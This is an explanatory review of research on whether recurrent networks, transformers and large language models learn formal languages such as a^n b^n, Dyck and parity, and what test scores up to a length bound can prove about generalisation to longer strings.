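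The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can compute it in general, but limits on running time and memory make it computable. Shaw and colleagues proved that a description length for transformers can match this limited version, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. Their proof builds a transformer that simulates a general-purpose computer. The program is stored in extra input vectors at the start of the context, and all the layers share the same weights. Describing the transformer then takes as many bits as the program, plus a constant. The guarantee applies to the best possible model as the limits grow, so it doesn't predict how well a particular small network will do.

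The training method replaces each weight with a probability distribution over values. The penalty for a weight is the divergence between its distribution and a shared one, which is a mixture of several bell curves. The penalty is small if most weights cluster at a few values. In the limit of very narrow curves, a value shared by 95% of the weights adds only 0.07 bits per weight. A weight that can vary without affecting the predictions adds almost nothing. The whole objective is smooth, so gradient descent can be used to minimise it.

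Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, where the network must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The task needs only one bit of memory, but transformers trained in the usual way often fail on strings longer than those they were trained on. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40. Shaw and colleagues also wrote a solution by hand as a short program, which a compiler translated into transformer weights.

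| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training label right. On the longer strings, the two that started from random weights scored little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

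Here the correct solution clearly scores best on the objective, but gradient descent didn't find it. The correct solution takes 870 bits in total, about 3,000 times fewer than the network that training found from random weights. That network compresses the data very poorly, since sending the 100,000 yes-or-no labels with no model would take only about 100,000 bits.

The compiled network also works only up to a limited length, because it processes one position per layer. Its 42 layers are just enough for the longest test strings.

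Training with Adam gave the 60.4% shown in the table, and training with plain stochastic gradient descent gave 49.6%, both well below the compiled network's score. Plain gradient descent also fitted the training labels much less well than Adam did.

To find out why, Shaw and colleagues studied a much simpler problem, in which a two-layer network only has to copy four binary digits. Weights set by hand gave a total description length of 99 bits, while the best training run from random weights gave 337. In the hand-set network, the shared distribution had a separate narrow peak for each value that the weights used. In the trained network, it had collapsed into a single broad peak, so no weight value could be encoded in few bits. Shaw and colleagues suggest this collapse as one possible cause of the failure, and propose looking for training methods that prevent it.

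## How do transformers and large language models do on the same languages?

Transformers have often done poorly on longer strings. Butoi and colleagues found that transformers did worse than recurrent networks on a Dyck language, and Shaw and colleagues found that they barely beat guessing on parity. But some transformers do extend a rule to strings ten times as long as any in training. Whether a rule can be written in a small programming language based on counting predicts fairly well whether transformers will extend it.

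### What length does to a transformer

A recurrent network applies the same update to symbol 500 as to symbol 5. A transformer needs another source of information about the order of the symbols, usually a position encoding. In the simplest kind, each position has its own learned vector, and training only adjusts the vectors for positions that occur in the training strings. If the longest training string has 64 symbols, the vector for position 65 still has its random starting values.

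Researchers can give every position vector some training by starting each training string at a random place in a longer context. However, a 64-symbol training string still contains no two symbols 100 places apart. Rotary encoding (RoPE) makes attention depend on the distance between symbols rather than on their absolute positions, but longer strings still contain distances that never came up in training. Some transformers have no position encoding but can still pick up the order of symbols, because the causal mask lets each position attend to one more symbol than the position before it.

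The other difficulty is that attention takes an average, so each symbol counts for less as the string gets longer. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) study a simple case, a one-layer transformer with equal attention weights that has to predict which symbols have not appeared yet. Its margin is the gap between the scores of legal and illegal symbols before softmax turns them into probabilities. The paper proves that if the margin is above C on inputs of one and two symbols, and the weights meet a further condition, the margin is above 2C/s on inputs of s symbols.

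The network therefore ranks the symbols correctly at every length, but the guaranteed margin shrinks as inputs get longer. With C = 10, a legal symbol is at least 22,000 times as probable as an illegal one on the shortest inputs, but the guaranteed ratio falls to 1.2 at 100 symbols. Rescaling the vectors to a standard size after attention can undo some of this shrinkage. Zsámboki and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a Dyck language with eight bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. The versions with this rescaling predicted next-symbol probabilities more accurately on longer strings.

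### C-RASP, a language of counting programs

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, define C-RASP, a programming language whose programs they can convert into transformers that work on inputs of any length. Each line of a program computes one value at every position in the string, either a whole number or a yes or no. Most operations combine values at the same position, for example by adding or comparing two numbers. The only operation that uses information from other positions counts how many positions so far have a "yes" on a given earlier line of the program.

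Their program for Dyck-1 has seven lines. The table runs it on the invalid string `())(`.

| Line of the program | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens: number of `(` so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closes: number of `)` so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation: closes > opens | no | no | yes | no |
| Number of violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched: no violations so far | yes | yes | no | no |
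| Balanced: opens = closes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Valid: matched and balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The last line gives the answer at each position. The answer is "yes" after two symbols, because `()` is a valid string, and "no" at the end.

A transformer can carry out a counting step by attending equally to every position, which gives the count divided by the number of positions. Dividing two counts by the same number does not change which is larger, so the transformer can still compare them. This construction needs no position encoding.

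Similar programs exist for a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n. For a^n b^n, the program checks that the two letters occur equally often and that no a comes after a b.

No C-RASP program can recognise unbounded Dyck-2, for much the same reason that no counter machine can. Information about earlier symbols reaches later positions only through the totals of the program's counting lines, and in long strings these totals have too few possible values to distinguish all the sequences of opening brackets.

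A limit on nesting removes this obstacle, because the program can then count opened and closed brackets separately for each level and bracket type. If one more round bracket has been opened than closed at level 3, the bracket now open at that level is round. Four levels and two bracket types need 16 counts, however long the string is.

### From programs to a prediction

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) predict that transformers will generalise to longer strings of a language if the language has a C-RASP program. Their prediction for transformers with learned position vectors uses a version of C-RASP with some added operations on positions.

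If a language has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner provably finds a transformer that generalises to longer inputs. For each n, the learner is given the correct outputs for every input of up to n/2 symbols. It picks a transformer that reproduces them all and has close to the lowest possible penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. One part of it discourages attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training. From some n onwards, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols.

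The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length in general once programs nest one count inside another, as the Dyck-1 program does.

The evidence that transformers will fail on problems C-RASP with positions cannot express is experimental, since the theorem does not prove this half of the prediction either. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that transformers failed to generalise to longer inputs on the problems of this type that they tested. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for studying transformers of this kind.

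### Dyck and addition from 32 to 256

Altabaa and colleagues tested the predictions of C-RASP and six other theories. For Dyck languages, they trained each network on 8,192 strings with 8, 16, 20, 24 or 32 bracket pairs, then tested it on 1,024 new strings at each of 19 lengths up to 256 pairs (512 brackets). They combined three network sizes with nine position encodings, two of which leave positions out, and ran each of the 27 configurations with five random seeds. A network passed if it got at least 90% of the strings completely right at every tested length.

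In binary addition, the size is the number of digits in each of the two numbers, and the network has to get every digit of the sum right.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained separate networks with rotary encoding at each size and tested them at that size. The table compares the two experiments.

| Task | C-RASP program? | Trained and tested at 256 | Trained up to 32, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
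| Dyck-1, at most 4 levels | yes | pass | fail |
| Dyck-1, no limit | yes | fail | pass (one run of 135) |
| Dyck-2, at most 4 levels | yes | pass | fail |
| Dyck-2, no limit | no | fail | fail |
| Binary addition | no | fail | fail |

The network that passed on unbounded Dyck-1 had four layers, no position encoding and a symbol marking the start of the string. The transformers that Yang and Chiang construct from C-RASP programs also have a start symbol and no position encoding. With rotary encoding, even networks trained on strings with 256 pairs passed only up to 64 pairs.

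The best positional encoding depended on the task. Fixed sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up a symbol by its position, and relative encodings worked for finding what followed an earlier copy of the current symbol.

### What one success in 135 runs shows

The passing network shows that gradient descent can find a solution to Dyck-1 that extends well beyond the training strings. Its result was not just luck in the test strings, because a network with a true accuracy of 85% would reach 90% on a sample of 1,024 less than once in 100,000 tries, and this one had to pass at 14 sizes above the training range. It also had to handle deeper nesting. Random strings with 256 pairs reach about 27 levels on average, while the deepest training string probably had around 20.

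Training does not reliably find a network that generalises to longer strings. Only one of five seeds with the same settings succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 70%. Altabaa and colleagues identified the successful network by its results on long strings. Someone testing only on short strings might have had no way to pick it out.

Passing is also a much weaker standard than following the rule without error. A network can get up to 10% of strings wrong at any size and still pass. Dyck-1 has about 10¹⁵⁰ strings with 256 pairs, so only a sample was tested at that size. The sample probably had no strings nested more than 60 levels deep, so a failure to count to 70 levels would have gone unnoticed.

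The theorem also assumes an idealised learner trained on every short string, whereas these networks were trained on about 1,640 of the 5.6 × 10¹⁶ Dyck-1 strings with 32 pairs.

### How well does C-RASP predict?

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of several theories with 16 length-generalisation results across all their tasks. C-RASP predicted 13 correctly, and the next best theory predicted 10. Two of C-RASP's three misses were the Dyck languages with limited nesting, which have C-RASP programs but on which the models did not generalise to length 256.

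The third task was to find what followed an earlier copy of the current symbol. C-RASP cannot express this task because its attention always weights all positions equally, yet five of the 27 configurations generalised to length 256. The lack of a C-RASP program for a task therefore does not prove that a transformer will fail on it.

Parity has no C-RASP program, which correctly predicted that the transformers would fail on it but did not explain why. They failed even on their training data, with at most 59% accuracy on training strings of eight bits. Only 256 such strings exist, and a network could have memorised them all, so the obstacle was in training rather than in what a counting program can express.

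Results on binary addition look similar. When Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested at the same size, accuracy on longer numbers rose with more data and varied widely between seeds. They also cite other researchers who trained transformers to add longer numbers by changing the position encoding.

### Regular languages up to length 500

A much larger test covers regular languages, which a machine with a fixed memory can recognise. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) identify exactly which regular languages have C-RASP programs. They show that all of these languages can be built from Dyck-1 languages with limited nesting, and give an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program.

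Two languages that look almost the same can differ in whether they have a C-RASP program. The language of strings built from the blocks `ab` and `bbaa`, in any order, has one, but replacing `bbaa` with `aabb` gives a language that does not.

In the second language, either letter may follow `aabba`, but only b may follow `abaab`. If we count each a as a step up and each b as a step down, both strings contain the same number of steps up and down at each level. They differ only in the order of the steps, and C-RASP cannot single out the most recent symbol.

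Counting is enough for the first language. When there is one more b than a, the string is either just after the first b of a `bbaa` block or just after its first a. In every complete `bbaa` block, the number of a's minus the number of b's drops once from 0 to −1 and once from −1 to −2. Drops from 0 to −1 therefore outnumber drops from −1 to −2 by one just after the first b, and the two are equal in number just after the first a.

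Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers without position encodings on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested on strings of up to 500 symbols, sampling 1,000 for each range of 50 lengths. After every symbol, the network had to output the state of a machine that recognises the language. For languages with C-RASP programs, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths. For the others, it fell sharply soon after those lengths. Ten times as much training data did not change this pattern, which also appeared for 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

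These results are hard to reconcile with the failures that Altabaa and colleagues found on Dyck languages with limited nesting, where the algebraic account predicts that networks should generalise to longer strings. How each group selected its networks may explain part of the difference. Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the settings for each language by accuracy on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five networks were perfect at the training lengths, and their main results show the best of those five. Their results are therefore better evidence that training can find a general solution than that a typical run will. Altabaa and colleagues also searched for the best configuration, but tried only five random starting points for each. The tasks differed too, and naming the machine's state gives the network more guidance than listing the legal next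 symbols.

### A transformer built for nesting

One modified transformer does generalise to longer Dyck-2 strings. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) replaces the usual position encoding with one that depends on the symbols. Each symbol shifts the network's position by a learned amount, and the network adds up these shifts. After training on Dyck-2, opening and closing brackets of the same type shifted the position in opposite directions, and the two types shifted it along different axes. A complete pair therefore returns the position to where it was before the pair opened.

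One-layer networks trained on strings of 32 symbols with at most four levels of nesting remained nearly perfect on strings four times as long and on strings with up to eight more levels. Transformers with rotary encoding and three other designs failed both tests, even with two layers.

The tests demonstrate success only on Dyck-2 with bounded nesting. The longer test strings had no extra nesting, and the deeper ones had at most twelve levels, which a machine with fixed memory can handle. The score also gave credit for partly correct sets of legal symbols, whereas Altabaa and colleagues required every set in a string to be right. Position alone cannot serve as a stack because `([` and `[(` lead to the same position, so the model has to recover the order by attending to the symbols.

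### Language models without special training

Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained models on the same tasks: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained a written explanation of the rule and three solved examples of size 12. The test strings had between 8 and 128 bracket pairs, with 128 sampled strings at each size.

With reasoning switched off, none of the models reached 90% at size 128 on binary addition or on Dyck-1 or Dyck-2, whether or not nesting was limited to four levels. Gemini was not tested on addition or on Dyck-2 with limited nesting. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are not the limit of what language models can do.

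This shows only whether accuracy drops as the input gets longer. It doesn't strictly test length generalisation, because nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows which bracket strings were in the training data.

The theories cover a single pass through the network. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can, in principle, carry out any computation, so it may still solve a task that has no C-RASP program. With a medium level of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity, but failed on Dyck and binary addition.

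On addition, between 3% and 25% of GPT-5's answers ran out of space, depending on the format, and Altabaa and colleagues counted these as wrong. Leaving them out would raise accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some middle sizes, but GPT-5 would still fail at size 128.

Altabaa and colleagues suspect the answer format as a source of error, and on Dyck it is demanding. For a string with 128 pairs, the model must write 257 lists of legal symbols, and one wrong list makes the whole answer wrong. Asking for the legal symbols at only one point in the string would show whether GPT-5 loses track of the brackets or makes mistakes while writing the long answer.

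## What does a perfect score up to a length bound prove?

When the longest training string has n = 20, the exhaustive a^n b^n test set of Abudy and colleagues goes up to n = 1,020. A network that makes no mistake for any n up to that bound has not necessarily learned the rule, because a machine with no counter can get the same score.

That machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and no other memory. Each symbol moves it to a new state that depends only on the current state and the symbol. To accept a^n b^n for every n up to 1,020 and reject everything else, it needs:

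- 1,021 states for the number of a's so far, from 0 to 1,020
- 1,020 states for the number of b's still to come, from 1,019 down to 0
- one state for strings that have already broken the rule

The automaton has 2,042 states, so 11 bits of memory are enough to store its current state, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. It classifies every string within the bound correctly but rejects every valid string beyond it.

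A small change lets it pass tests of its predictions too. At the 1,021st a, it stays in the state for 1,020 instead of rejecting the string, and keeps predicting another a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3. Its cross-entropy on the test set then exactly equals that of a golden network, but on a^5000 b^5000 it predicts the end of the string after only 1,020 b's.

The same construction works for any bound N, with 2N + 2 states. Agreement up to a bound therefore proves nothing about longer strings unless we also assume something about the size and kind of rule the network has learned.

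### The machines that a pass rules out

A perfect score does exclude machines that are too small. After each number of a's from 0 to 1,020, a machine that passes must be in a different state, because it has to wait for a different number of b's. The same reasoning applies to the states it passes through while reading the b's. The table gives the smallest machine that can predict the right set of legal symbols at every step. (It needs no state for broken strings, because the test contains none.)

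| Test set | Smallest machine that passes |
|---|---|
| a^n b^n up to n = 1,020 | 2,041 states |
| Dyck-1 up to length 10 | 6 states |
| Dyck-2 up to length 10 | 63 states |

A perfect score on the Dyck-2 set is therefore compatible with a memory of six bits.

### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study up to what length two rules must agree on every string to prove that they are the same. They take a class of rules, such as finite automata, and a limit c on their size. The length complexity is the smallest n such that any two different rules within the limit disagree on some string of at most n symbols. If the true rule and the learned rule are both in the class and within the limit, agreement on every string of up to n symbols proves that they are the same.

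The length complexity is always finite. It is the length of the longest string needed to tell apart any two differing rules up to a given size, using the shortest string on which each pair disagrees, and there are only finitely many such pairs.

For automata with at most c states, labels for all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to determine the language. In a talk on related work, Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two states and the letters `a` and `b`, so strings of up to two symbols are enough. Suppose the empty string, `a`, `aa` and `bb` are valid, and `b`, `ab` and `ba` are not. The start state must accept because the empty string is valid. Reading `a` keeps the automaton in that state because `a` is valid, and reading `b` moves it to the other state, which rejects, because `b` is invalid. From the rejecting state, `a` leaves the automaton where it is because `ba` is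 invalid, and `b` returns it to the start state because `bb` is valid. These seven labels determine every transition, and the automaton accepts exactly the strings with an even number of `b`s.

The conclusion depends on the two-state limit. A three-state automaton that accepts everything except strings with exactly one b gives the same seven labels and makes its first error on `bbb`.

The general proof by Chen and colleagues adds up three lengths. Take an automaton with c states, none of them redundant.

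1. Some string of at most c − 1 symbols leads to each state, because a shortest route never visits a state twice.
2. One further symbol makes the move that we want to identify.
3. A continuation of at most c − 2 symbols is enough to tell the state it arrives in from any other.

The last step follows from grouping the states by how they respond to continuations. Before any further symbols are read, there are two groups, the states that accept and those that reject. Allowing continuations of up to one symbol, then two, and so on, splits groups whose states respond differently. If one increase in length split no group, no later increase would either, so each increase must split at least one group until every state is alone. Starting from two groups, this takes at most c − 2 increases.

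The automaton that stops at n = 1,020 and a similar one that stops at n = 1,021 first disagree on a^1021 b^1021, which has 2,042 symbols. The second automaton has 2,044 states, for which the bound is 4,086 symbols, so the disagreement falls within the bound.

Chen and colleagues also identify the best possible learner for this setting, which picks the simplest rule that fits every label. If the simplest rule is the one with the shortest description, this is the MDL principle. This learner always finds the true rule once the labelled strings reach the length complexity. No learner can guarantee this with shorter strings, because two different rules would fit all the labels and the learner could pick the wrong one. Even with the best learner, confirming that the strings are long enough requires an upper limit on the size of the true rule as well as the labels.

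### Machines with a counter

No finite automaton recognises a^n b^n for every n, so the 2c − 2 bound does not apply when comparing a network with the true rule. Any class of machines that includes the true rule must allow at least a counter.

Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013), in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete*, prove a bound for machines with one counter and only one possible move at each step. If two such machines differ at all, they differ on a string whose length is at most a polynomial in their number of states. Small machines of this kind exist for a^n b^n, Dyck-1 and the addition language, so this theorem is the closest to what a tester would want. If a network worked like a one-counter machine with a handful of states, it could not follow the rule for very long before first breaking it. However, Böhm and colleagues did not calculate the polynomial,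 considering the calculation tedious and not very informative, so the theorem does not give a length at which a test could stop.

*Shortest paths in one-counter systems* (2015) gives an explicit bound for a simpler question, whether a one-counter machine accepts any string at all. If a machine with n states accepts any string, it accepts one of at most 14n² symbols. Suppose we want to know whether a five-state counter machine ever accepts a string in which an a follows a b. Running it alongside a three-state automaton that looks for this pattern gives a machine with 15 states. If the five-state machine ever accepts such a string, it accepts one of at most 14 × 15² = 3,150 symbols.

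### Grammars

The grammar for a^n b^n has just two rules, so one might hope that a limit on the size of the grammar would rule out sudden failures. But grammars can also describe such failures briefly. Consider these rules, with i running from 1 to 9:

- A₀ → a and Aᵢ → Aᵢ₋₁Aᵢ₋₁, so that Aᵢ produces 2ⁱ a's
- B₀ → b and Bᵢ → Bᵢ₋₁Bᵢ₋₁, which do the same for b's
- S₀ → A₀B₀ or ε, and Sᵢ → AᵢSᵢ₋₁Bᵢ or Sᵢ₋₁

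The derivation starts from S₉, and each step either adds 2ⁱ letters on each side or adds none, so the choices are the binary digits of n. The grammar generates a^n b^n for every n from 0 to 1,023 and nothing else. It has 40 rules, compared with the automaton's 2,042 states, and every four extra rules roughly double the cut-off. With 100 rules, it would generate a^n b^n up to n = 33,554,431.

Chen and colleagues prove that there is no computable bound on the length complexity of context-free grammars in general. If a program could take a grammar size and return a sufficient length, we could decide whether any two grammars generate the same language by checking every string up to that length, since an algorithm can test whether a grammar generates a given string. But no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of grammars, as has long been known. The problem is undecidable even for linear grammars,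 whose rules have at most one placeholder on the right-hand side, as in S → aSb.

The required length for each grammar size is still a definite, finite number, but no algorithm can return it, or anything larger, for every size. Conversely, if an algorithm can decide whether two rules of some class are equivalent, a search through all pairs up to a given size can find the length complexity.

Better results are still possible for particular languages. An algorithm can decide whether a given grammar generates exactly a^n b^n by checking that the a's always come first and then comparing the possible pairs of counts. A bound for this language is therefore computable, although the 40-rule grammar shows that the bound grows at least exponentially with the number of rules.

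Recognising Dyck-2 or arithmetic syntax requires a stack, but a deterministic machine is enough. Equivalence is decidable for deterministic stack machines, a result Böhm and colleagues credit to Géraud Sénizergues, so a computable length bound must exist here too. However, they describe an enormous gap between the best upper and lower limits on the problem's difficulty known in 2013, so the result doesn't give testers a usable length.

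### Transformers and Hilbert's tenth problem

For transformers, the natural class of rules is C-RASP, the language of counting programs. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang and colleagues prove that this class has no computable length bound either, even for programs of depth two, where one count depends on another.

The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string if and only if it encodes a solution, where the number of x's in the string is the value of x.

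Addition is easy, because the program can check that the x's and y's together are as many as the z's. For multiplication, the string must have a special form. With capital letters as extra symbols, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes:

`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

There are two x's, three y's and six z's. The spaces are only for legibility. The program checks at every y that the z's read so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y that the z's and Z's are equal in number. Every block of z's must therefore be as long as the run of x's. There is one such block for each y, so the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's.

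A longer equation becomes a series of such steps, written in sequence in the same string. The program also checks that each variable has the same value throughout. It therefore accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution, and none otherwise. With a computable bound, we could decide whether the equation has a solution by comparing this program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to the bound. Since no algorithm can decide this for every equation, there is no computable bound.

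The talk by Yang and colleagues uses the equation x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴, with the solution 95,800, 217,519, 414,560 and 422,481. Roger Frye found by computer search in 1988 that this is the smallest solution in positive whole numbers. A program for this equation that also requires the numbers to be positive accepts only strings that contain one letter at least 422,481⁴ times. It rejects every string shorter than about 3 × 10²² symbols, so no practical test could distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.

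Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for extremely long strings is one reason transformers fail to generalise perfectly to longer inputs. This is a weak explanation of failures on simple languages, because the theorem concerns the worst programs of a given size, and the programs that encode hard equations are very different from the seven-line program for Dyck-1.

Chen and colleagues had earlier found computable bounds for parts of C-RASP. In the simplest part, a program accepts a string of 0s and 1s if the share of 1s is above some threshold, up to a small constant correction. If all the program's numbers are at most T, two different thresholds differ by at least 1/T², so a string of roughly T² symbols can have a share of 1s between them. For a restricted set of two-layer programs with K counts in the first layer, the bound grows like T raised to a multiple of K.

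These two-layer programs leave out comparisons that use constants, such as "at most four more a's than b's". Yang and colleagues show that without such comparisons the programs cannot express even Dyck languages with limited nesting. In their talk, Chen and colleagues list the extension to Dyck-1 as future work.

### Fixed precision

The result on Hilbert's tenth problem applies to transformers that do not round numbers inside attention and can therefore average exactly over any number of symbols. A transformer that rounds there can only count up to some fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists in this case and grows exponentially with the size of the program or transformer.

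They also show that the exponential growth is unavoidable. A program that accepts just the string of 1,000,000 a's only has to store that number, which takes 20 binary digits. On every shorter string, it gives the same answers as a program that rejects everything. Each extra digit doubles the length a test must reach to tell the two programs apart.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give a bound directly in terms of the transformers' dimensions. Two fixed-precision transformers that produce the same outputs on every string up to length C produce the same outputs on all strings. C is the smaller of these two values:

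$$C_0 = r\left[L_s D_s |F|^{d_s+1} + L_t D_t |F|^{d_t+1}\right] + 1, \qquad C_1 = \binom{rL_s + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The subscript or letter s marks the learned transformer, and t marks the transformer that represents the true rule. L is the number of layers, D the width of the network and d the width of each attention head. |F| is the number of values a stored number can take, |Σ| is the size of the alphabet, and r is a constant that depends on F.

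The proof relies on an unusual property of these transformers, which is that later symbols cannot undo an earlier symbol's effect on what attention can pick up. Each transformer therefore behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left, although it can stay in one state for any number of symbols. Henry and colleagues combine the two transformers into a single automaton of this kind, with a state for disagreement. If any string leads to that state, we can delete all the symbols that left the automaton where it was. The shortened string still leads there and has at most one symbol per change of state, and C is an upper limit on the number of changes.

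The lengths these bounds require are far too large to test. With 16-bit numbers and heads of width 64, |F| is up to 65,536, and the power in C₀ alone is about 10³¹³. C₁ does not depend on the width, but it still contains r. Henry and colleagues state that their constants are too large to give realistic lengths for actual models. They also prove that any bound of this type must grow at least in proportion to |F|.

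None of the a^n b^n or Dyck languages in the earlier experiments fits the lemma. A machine for Dyck-1 must return to its starting state after reading `()`, even if nesting is limited to one level, but these transformers never return to a state they have left. A fixed-precision transformer of this type must therefore fail at some length on both a^n b^n and Dyck-1, and no test is needed to establish this.

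### Putting in numbers for an LSTM

The LSTMs that Lan and colleagues trained on a^n b^n have three hidden units, so they carry six numbers from one symbol to the next, three in the memory cell and three in the hidden vector. At 32 bits each, these take 192 bits, which makes the network a finite automaton with up to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, states. The 2c − 2 bound would require agreement on all strings of up to about 10⁵⁸ symbols.

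Because it has finitely many states, the network also cannot be right for every n. Some two different numbers of a's must leave it in the same state, and it will then predict the same number of b's for both. This also applies to the golden LSTM when it runs on a computer, which has to round. Lan and colleagues describe that LSTM as correct for any n, which is true of the mathematical network, and tested it up to n = 1,500.

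A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next one needs 25 digits, so adding 1 gives 16,777,216 again. The golden network's counter stays there however many a's follow. It then counts down correctly and predicts the end after 16,777,216 b's, just as the modified automaton did after 1,020. The limit depends on the number format:

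| Number format | Last exact count | First n that fails |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, wide range) | 256 | 257 |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 16,777,216 | 16,777,217 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | one more |

A test up to n = 1,020 would therefore find the limit of a golden network that kept its count in bfloat16, but not the limit of one that kept it in half precision. At 32 bits, the first string that fails has about 34 million symbols, which is long but feasible to test.

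Rounding can also help if we assume that the network counts with a single counter, equal steps up and down, and a constant forget gate. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the gate either is exactly 1 or leaks by at least 2⁻²⁴ at each step. Since a leak of δ per step causes an error of about δn² symbols, even the smallest leak causes an error of a whole symbol by n = 4,096. A perfect score up to slightly beyond that length would therefore show that the gate does not leak. At n = 1,020, the error would be only about 0.06 of a symbol, and the network could still pass. Under these assumptions, a few thousand test strings are enough for a proof that the general bound could not provide with strings of 10⁵⁸ symbols.

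### The labels that the theorems require

Chen and colleagues assume that the learner gets a label, valid or invalid, for every string up to the given length. For a^n b^n, which uses two letters, the learner would need about 10⁶¹⁴ labels to cover strings of up to 2,040 symbols. The practical test set has 1,021 valid strings, which cover only some of the invalid strings.

The theorems also require exact agreement. A perfect score under a lenient pass mark, or a cross-entropy that matches the optimum to two decimal places, does not meet this condition.

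Henry and colleagues replace the complete list with a random sample. If two fixed-precision transformers disagree on at most a share ε of random strings up to some length K, and K is sufficiently larger than C, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. The sampled strings need to be long because short ones rarely take the combined automaton through all its changes of state. Suppose it has to change state ten times before it settles, and each random symbol from a two-letter alphabet has an even chance of causing the next change. A string of ten symbols has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing all ten changes, while a string of 20 has a better than even chance, so doubling the length makes these informative strings about 600 times as common.

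The experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern. When the task was to detect whether all the letters of an alphabet had appeared, transformers trained on longer strings needed far fewer training strings to do well at five times the training length.

For a^n b^n, a guarantee of this type would say very little even if it applied, because almost every random string is invalid.

### What one error proves

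A single error proves that a model has not learned a language exactly, without any of these assumptions. The best LSTM that Lan and colleagues trained fails at n = 73, so it has not learned a^n b^n exactly, regardless of its size or its results on other strings. The tester only has to confirm that the error is real, by checking the expected answer and repeating the run at higher precision. If the error disappears in 64-bit arithmetic, as the golden network's error at n = 16,777,217 would, the cause may be rounding rather than the learned weights.

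A perfect score up to a length bound rules out only the alternatives that would have failed within that bound. The ReLU network that Lan and colleagues trained to minimise description length made no errors up to n = 35,000. This rules out every finite automaton with 35,000 states or fewer, but not a larger one that counts to 35,000 and stops. Testing to 70,000 would rule out that automaton, but not one that counts to 70,000 and stops.

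## What can looking inside the network add?

A network's weights determine what it does at every length, including lengths that no test reaches. If the network is small enough, we can work through its equations and prove that it follows the rule.

### Proof from the weights

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* gives such a proof for an a^n b^n network with a single hidden unit, which acts as a counter. The counter is 0 after the start marker, and each later symbol changes it:

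$$c_t = c_{t-1} + 2a_t - 1$$

Here a_t is 1 if the symbol is an a and 0 if it is a b. The network then computes three outputs and divides each by their sum to get probabilities:

- for a: 7/3, or 0 if the latest symbol is a b
- for b: 1 if the counter is above zero, and 0 otherwise
- for the end symbol: always σ(−15), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷

The proof is by induction. The counter starts at 0 and each a adds 2 − 1 = 1, so after k a's it equals k. Each b subtracts 1, so after n a's and k b's it equals n − k. That leaves only four cases:

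| Latest symbol | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | a |
| any a | above 0 | 7/3 | 1 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| b, with more to come | above 0 | 0 | 1 | b |
| last b | 0 | 0 | 0 | end |

The experiment left out the empty string, so the first symbol is always an a. After the last b, the end symbol gets a probability of 1 because its output, though tiny, is the only one left. None of these predictions depends on n, so the four rows cover every string in the language. The network also rejects all other strings, because the first illegal symbol never gets a probability above about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

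These small errors still add up over a long string. When generating 2.3 million b's in a row, the network would have a 50% chance of stopping too early.

The paper has proofs for six tasks:

| Task | What the paper proves for every length |
|---|---|
| a^n b^n, a^n b^(2n), a^n b^n c^n | probabilities correct to within 10⁻⁶ |
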